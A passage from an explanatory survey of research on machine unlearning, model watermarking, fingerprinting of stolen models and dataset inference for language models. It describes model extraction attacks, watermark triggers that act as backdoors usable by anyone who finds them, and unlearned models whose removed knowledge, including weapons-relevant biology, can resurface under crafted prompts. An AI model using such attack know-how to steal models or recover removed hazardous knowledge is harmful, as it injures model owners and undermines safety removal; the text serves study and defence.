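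Thudi and colleagues note that a proof of computation doesn't stop an owner from choosing forged batches and then computing with them honestly, so there must also be controls on where the data comes from. *zkUnlearner* (2025) combines zero-knowledge proofs of unlearning with defences against two known forging attacks.

### How much one record matters

A record that barely influenced the model leaves little to unlearn. Differentially private SGD (DP-SGD) limits this influence during training by capping the size of each record's gradient and adding random noise at every step. The usual guarantee covers the worst case, in which a record's gradient reaches the cap and no other record's gradient points in the same direction.

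*Gradients Look Alike*, the 2024 paper by Thudi, Jia and three co-authors, calculates the guarantee for individual records instead. If many other records produce gradients similar to a given record's, removing that record hardly changes the range of likely updates, and the noise hides the difference. The paper adds up this privacy loss over a whole training run and finds that many records in standard test datasets have a much stronger privacy guarantee than the worst-case one, while unusual records gain less.

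This helps identify which deletions need the most care. An unusual record, such as a rare medical case, can influence a model more than one of a thousand similar records. But Bourtoule and colleagues require that a deleted record have no influence at all, so even a small influence is too much. A record's protection also depends on the rest of the dataset, so it can weaken when similar records are deleted.

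### Forgetting in language models

Full retraining is usually too expensive for a large language model. A developer can exactly delete data added during fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, by keeping a small separate module for each shard of that data and discarding the module trained on the affected shard. This method can't remove data used in the original training.

Most methods for language models are therefore approximate. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the unwanted text but often makes the model write worse in general. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) treats the text as an example of a bad answer, which does less damage. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal representation of the text.

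*The Erasure Illusion*, Jia's preprint with Taoran Li, Jonas Guan and Chandrasekaran, examines how developers test unlearning methods. It distinguishes deleting particular records, which may be enough for privacy, from removing the knowledge a model drew from them, which copyright and safety may require. Most tests check only the text chosen for removal, so a model that no longer recites a novel could pass them and still write about its plot and characters. The preprint cites *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a 2024 preprint by A. Feder Cooper, Choquette-Choo and others, on the gap between what unlearning does and what people expect of it. People may expect it to stop a model from reconstructing the removed material through paraphrase or inference.

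To expose the gap, Jia and his co-authors generate new sentences related to the removed text. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on that text to see which other sentences become more likely. The model then repeatedly rephrases sentences, favouring words that are more likely under the fine-tuned copy and moving each sentence away from the removed text in the model's internal representation. They keep a sentence only if it reads fluently, became clearly more likely after the fine-tuning and is far enough from the original. About 100 such sentences are enough for a test.

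They applied NPO and RMU to three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. With each method, they made separate versions of each model to forget three sets of texts: a fantasy novel, a set of toxic comments and a collection of biology texts relevant to weapons. This gave 18 unlearned models. They measured forgetting with seven common tests. Three were forms of membership inference, and the others checked how much probability the model assigned to the text, whether a crafted prompt could bring it back, how easily the model relearned it and whether traces survived in earlier layers.

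A test that measures loss of knowledge should give the removed text and the new sentences similar scores. The average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation in 77 of 126 comparisons (61.1%). These included 38 of the 42 comparisons for the novel, along with 22 for the biology texts and 17 for the toxic comments. No test was consistent throughout. In nine of the 77, the new sentences seemed more thoroughly forgotten than the original text, so the other 68 (54% of all comparisons) support the paper's main claim that tests overstate forgetting.

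The experiment lacks a comparison needed to support that claim. The models wrote the new sentences themselves, and the selection favours sentences to which the original model already assigned high probability. Some might therefore score as remembered even on a model never trained on the novel. Jia and his co-authors left out comparisons with retrained models because they considered them impractical. But their models had learned the novel through fine-tuning, so they could have made the comparison by repeating the fine-tuning without the novel, which would have taken a modest amount of computation.

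The models had also trained on fan fiction based on the novel. The unlearning step didn't target the fan fiction, so some knowledge of the plot could survive even if every trace of the book itself were gone. This setup is realistic because people discuss popular books all over the internet. A request to forget one file may therefore be too narrow to remove the model's knowledge of its contents.

*Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) supports the broader concern by testing models with questions that were rephrased or required one step of reasoning. Existing methods struggled to make models forget the answers to these questions. After unlearning with gradient ascent, the correct answer could still appear in a model's middle layers. These are failures of the unlearning methods, whereas *The Erasure Illusion* is about tests that miss such failures.

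To test whether a model has lost a piece of knowledge, Jia and his co-authors recommend using many examples that express it, kept separate from the text to be removed. They don't know what would make such a test set good enough. They also accept that reliable tests may be impossible, in which case unlearning may be the wrong tool for protecting copyright or preventing dangerous uses.

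## Tracing stolen models and training data

Jia has co-developed two methods for recognising copied models and one for recognising training data. A company that suspects a rival of copying its model must show that the two models are related, and a novelist who wants a model to forget her book must first show that the model learned from it. Neither can count on seeing the training log, so the evidence has to come from the finished model.

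*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) describes model extraction, in which someone with query access to a secret model uses its answers as labels to train a substitute. The thief never sees the original weights, and the substitute may have a different architecture, so comparing the two models' weights doesn't help identify the copy.

### Watermarks that survive copying

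A model's owner can prepare for theft by training a watermark into the model before releasing it. The owner adds a secret trigger to some inputs, gives them a wrong label and includes them in the training data. For a clothing classifier, for example, the owner might put a small white square on pictures of sneakers and label them "ankle boot". A rival's model that makes the same strange mistake is probably a copy.

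Watermarking works when the thief takes the weights, but the watermark tends to be lost in extraction, when the thief trains a substitute on the model's answers. A large network has enough spare capacity to learn the secret examples separately from its normal task. The thief sends ordinary pictures, which don't trigger the watermark, so the substitute doesn't learn it.

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2021), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, make the model use the same internal features for the watermark and for normal inputs. They measure how well the two mix with the soft nearest neighbour loss (SNNL). For N inputs, some of them watermarked sneakers and the rest real boots, it is

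SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σ_(j of the same kind as i) exp(−dᵢⱼ²/T) / Σ_(all k) exp(−dᵢₖ²/T) ]

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the network's internal representations of inputs i and j, T controls how quickly a neighbour's weight falls with distance, and both sums exclude i. If two watermarked sneakers form one tight pair and two boots form another far away, the SNNL is close to 0. If all four are equally far from one another, only one of each input's three neighbours is of its own kind, so the SNNL is log 3, about 1.10.

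The owner wants a high value, so training lowers

cross-entropy − κ · SNNL

where κ sets the importance of mixing relative to accuracy. A substitute that learns from the model's answers to recognise boots then tends to pick up the reaction to the white square as well. A thief who tries to remove that reaction also damages the substitute's accuracy on real boots.

To test a suspect model, the owner needs the secret inputs and permission to query the model. The owner counts how often it gives the watermark label, then uses a t-test, a standard comparison of averages, to check whether an unrelated model would do so less often. Jia and his co-authors tried the method on three sets of small images and on Speech Commands, a set of short recordings of spoken words. An owner could claim ownership with 95% confidence using fewer than 100 queries to the stolen copy, and the watermark lowered the original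 model's accuracy by less than 0.81 percentage points on average.

The test can miss a copy that picked up the watermark only weakly. It can also wrongly flag an unrelated model if sneakers and boots are easy to confuse anyway, so the owner has to know how often unrelated models make the same mistake. The owner should also be able to prove that the triggers existed before the dispute, since anyone can search a rival's model for odd mistakes and call them a watermark afterwards. A signed and timestamped record, like the one in proof-of-learning, would prove this.

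Watermarking may do more harm than the small loss of accuracy suggests. *Reliable Model Watermarking* argues that learning wrong labels always harms a model somewhat, and that researchers underestimate the harm because standard tests hardly detect it. A test set of normal clothing pictures, for example, contains no sneakers with white squares. The owner has also in effect planted a backdoor in their own product, and anyone who discovers the trigger can use it.

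Entangled watermarks have held up well in later tests against model extraction, the kind of theft they were designed for. *ModelGiF* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the watermarks identified extracted copies almost perfectly on two image datasets. On the harder dataset, however, they did about as well as guessing when the thief had the original weights and either retrained every layer or deleted some of the weights.

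### Comparing models through their explanations

An owner who released a model without a watermark can still compare it with a suspected copy. The comparison is hard because independently trained models for the same task agree on most inputs, and their weights may not be comparable. *A Zest of LIME* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares simple approximations of the reasons for each model's answers.

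LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) is an older tool for explaining a model's individual predictions. It divides a picture into patches, hides different combinations of them and records the model's scores each time. It then fits a linear model to predict those scores based on which patches were hidden. The fitted weights indicate how much each patch mattered.

Zest does this for a set of reference pictures from the training data and joins all the fitted weights into one long list, a, which serves as the model's signature. The distance between models with signatures a and b is the cosine distance:

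1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose a picture is divided into three patches. A model with patch weights (3, 1, 0) and a suspect model with weights (2, 1, 0) both rely mainly on the first patch, and the distance between them is about 0.01. A third model with weights (0, 1, 3) may give the same answer, but it relies mainly on the last patch, and its distance from the first model is 0.9. The models' architectures don't matter because the patches are the same for every model.

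The standard setting uses 128 pictures with 1,000 masked versions of each, for a total of 128,000 queries. The suspect's service must return scores. In *Bad Citrus* (2022), Severi, Pearce and Oprea consider LIME inapplicable when a service returns only labels.

To interpret a distance, the owner needs to know how far apart unrelated models usually are. The instructions for the released code, *Zest-Model-Distance*, recommend training at least five pairs of unrelated models with the same datasets and architectures as the two in question. The owner then divides the suspect model's distance by the average distance within these pairs. A result below 1 counts as evidence that the models are related.

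Taken literally, this rule could flag around half of all unrelated models, because they fall on both sides of their own average. An owner would need a threshold well below 1, and *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023) notes that methods of this kind are sensitive to the choice of threshold. Jia's later work on outsourced training avoids the problem by comparing whole distributions of Zest distances.

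The suspect model's architecture also affects the result, and the owner may not know it. Severi and his co-authors compared 13 ready-made CIFAR-10 classifiers, ten of which shared an architecture family with at least one other in the set. For nine of those ten, the nearest model by cosine distance came from the same family, although none was a copy. A reference distance based on the wrong architecture could make a model that wasn't stolen look suspicious.

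In *Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues compared Zest with other methods, including a very simple one of their own. The simple method queries the suspect model on pictures that the owner's model gets wrong and checks whether the suspect gives the same wrong answers. Each method had 100 queries and a threshold that kept false accusations to 5%.

| How the rival made the copy | Copies caught by Zest | Copies caught by shared mistakes |
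|---|---|---|
| Took the model unchanged | 100% | 100% |
| Stored the weights at lower precision | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned the model | 100% | 100% |
| Transferred it to other data | 78% | 100% |
| Deleted some of the weights | 86% | 91% |
| Extracted it from its scores | 74% | 78% |
| Extracted it from its labels | 38% | 46% |
| Extracted it from its labels, with extra training to avoid detection | 29% | 92% |

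Zest caught most reused models but missed 62% of the copies that rivals had extracted from labels alone. The comparison puts Zest at a disadvantage because it uses only 100 queries, less than a thousandth of Zest's standard 128,000. But a rival may notice and block an owner who sends that many, and the simple method does at least as well in every row without fitting any linear models. Godinot and colleagues also point out that fingerprinting, unlike watermarking, has no theoretical guarantee about false alarms, and that existing test sets contain too many easy cases.

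Zest distances seem less informative for models that do different tasks. When Song and colleagues compared 17 models for different visual tasks, Zest's ranking of how closely the tasks were related correlated at 0.36 with a ranking based on reusing the models. Their method reached 0.83, but it needs the models' gradients, which an outsider with only query access doesn't have.

### Why tests on single texts mislead

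*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) proposed using a classifier's training data as a fingerprint to identify stolen copies. A classifier tends to place its training examples farther from the boundaries between classes than examples it wasn't trained on, and a copy inherits some of this difference. The difference is tiny for a single example, but an owner can combine many examples to detect it.

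A writer who wants to know whether a language model learned from her text would naturally start with membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss on a passage and treats a low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it. A predictable sentence has a low loss even if the model never trained on it, so a newer test, Min-K% Prob, scores only the least likely words in the passage.

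In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues examined why such tests had seemed to work. The usual benchmark, WikiMIA, treats Wikipedia text from before 2023 as training data and newer text as unseen data. Min-K% Prob scored an AUC of about 0.7 on it. The AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

The two groups also differ in date, though. Newer articles cover new events and may use different wording, which alone can make them less predictable to a model. Maini and his co-authors checked this with Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They replaced the older articles with others from the same period that Pythia had never trained on. The AUC was still about 0.7, so the test was misclassifying unseen articles as training data because they were old.

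When they compared training and unseen Wikipedia text from the same source and period, the AUC fell to about 0.5. It was near 0.4 for scientific papers and for a collection of web pages, which is worse than chance. Other tests did well on one kind of text and worse than chance on another. Differences in topic can mislead in the same way as differences in date, for instance if someone compares a novelist's fantasy books with her unpublished essays.

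It is hard to tell whether a language model was trained on a particular text, partly because the model is typically trained on each text only once, among trillions of words. SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* describes a stronger test. It requires the ability to compute the model's gradients and a random sample of its training data, which can be less than 0.001% of the total, but an outside writer normally has neither.

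### Adding up weak signals

Dataset inference for language models needs a suspect set, such as passages from a published novel, and a held-out set of similar passages that the developer can't have seen, such as unpublished drafts. The test also needs the model's loss on each passage. Maini and colleagues expect a trusted arbiter, such as a law enforcement agency, to get access to these losses and run the test.

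The arbiter splits each collection into halves, A and B, and computes 52 membership scores for every passage. Many are variations on the same idea, such as comparing the model's loss with that of a second model or measuring how much typing errors raise the loss. Using only the A halves, the arbiter fits a linear model to output 0 for suspect passages and 1 for held-out ones. This identifies the scores that help distinguish the two groups for this kind of text.

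The arbiter then applies the fitted model to the B halves, which were not used in the fitting, and runs a t-test on the outputs. If the outputs for the suspect passages average significantly closer to 0, the arbiter concludes that the developer trained on them. Fitting and testing on the same passages would be unfair, because a model with 52 scores can easily fit accidental differences.

The experiments used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights and all 20 subsets of the Pile, a public training collection that includes Wikipedia, scientific papers, books and web pages. With the largest model and 1,000 passages from each side, the p-value was below the 0.1 threshold for every subset, and often below 10⁻³⁰. About 100 passages were enough for more than half the subsets. Detection was easier with larger models and with training data that contained duplicates, probably because both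 lead to more memorisation.

The team checked for false positives by comparing two groups of 500 unseen passages from each subset. None of the 20 comparisons gave a p-value below 0.1. The p-values were all above 0.5 according to the paper's introduction, but only above 0.1 according to the caption of its main chart.

The threshold is stricter than it looks. The team repeats the test with ten random splits and combines the ten p-values as

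1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

which is never lower than the highest of the ten. Ten values of 0.05 give 0.40, and ten values of 0.01 give just under 0.10. An accidental low value in one split therefore can't produce a positive result.

### What a p-value establishes

Suppose the novelist submits 100 published and 100 unpublished passages for a single test. The published ones average 0.47 and the unpublished ones 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. The gap is 0.06, and its standard error is

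0.2 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.028

The gap is therefore about 2.1 standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.02. This means that if the two kinds of passage had the same average score, a gap at least this large in the suspected direction would turn up about 2% of the time.

A p-value of 0.02 doesn't mean there is a 98% chance that the developer used the novel. If an arbiter hears 1,000 such claims, of which 100 are true, and accepts every claim with a p-value of 0.02 or less, the arbiter will accept about 18 of the 900 false ones. Even if the arbiter also accepts all 100 true claims, about 15% of the accepted claims will be wrong.

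The p-value also doesn't show what caused the gap. An editor may have polished the published passages, which could make them easier for any language model to predict. With 1,000 passages of each kind and the same averages, the p-value would drop to about 10⁻¹¹, but editing could still account for the whole gap. A high p-value doesn't rule out training on the novel either, since the sample may be too small or the novel's effect on the model too weak to detect.

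This is why Maini and colleagues require the two sets to come from the same distribution. They suggest using rejected drafts, but these may differ from the published text because an author usually rejects a draft for a reason. The false-positive experiments don't test this case, since they compared unseen passages from the same subset that nobody had sorted into kept and rejected. The held-out text must also have stayed private, which rules out anything the author has posted online.

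Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) reject this kind of evidence altogether. To measure how often a test wrongly identifies text as training data, one would have to run it on versions of the model trained without that text. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know exactly what else was in the training data, and retraining a large model is too expensive. On this view, the Pythia results show that the method works when researchers already have matching unseen text, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate for a particular author's drafts and a particular commercial model. The objection seems right if a court wants a numerical error rate, but a low p-value could still justify an order to disclose the training data, which would settle the matter more directly.

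Two methods from 2025 don't need access to the model's loss, which many commercial services hide. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* uses only the model's text output, though it can fail if the developer trained on fewer than half of the disputed samples. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the disputed dataset and measures how much its output on the rest changes. The change tends to be larger if the model had already trained on the data. A tester still needs a fair comparison, which means knowing how large a change to expect for similar text the model has never seen.

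Zhang and colleagues propose two kinds of evidence that avoid this problem. One is getting the model to reproduce the disputed text. The other is a canary, a random string that the author inserts into the text before publication. If the author draws the string at random from a list of 1,000, a model that wasn't trained on it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it the highest probability on the list. The author knows this figure because she made the random choice herself. But a canary can't help with a book already published without one, and a model can learn from a book without being able to reproduce its text.
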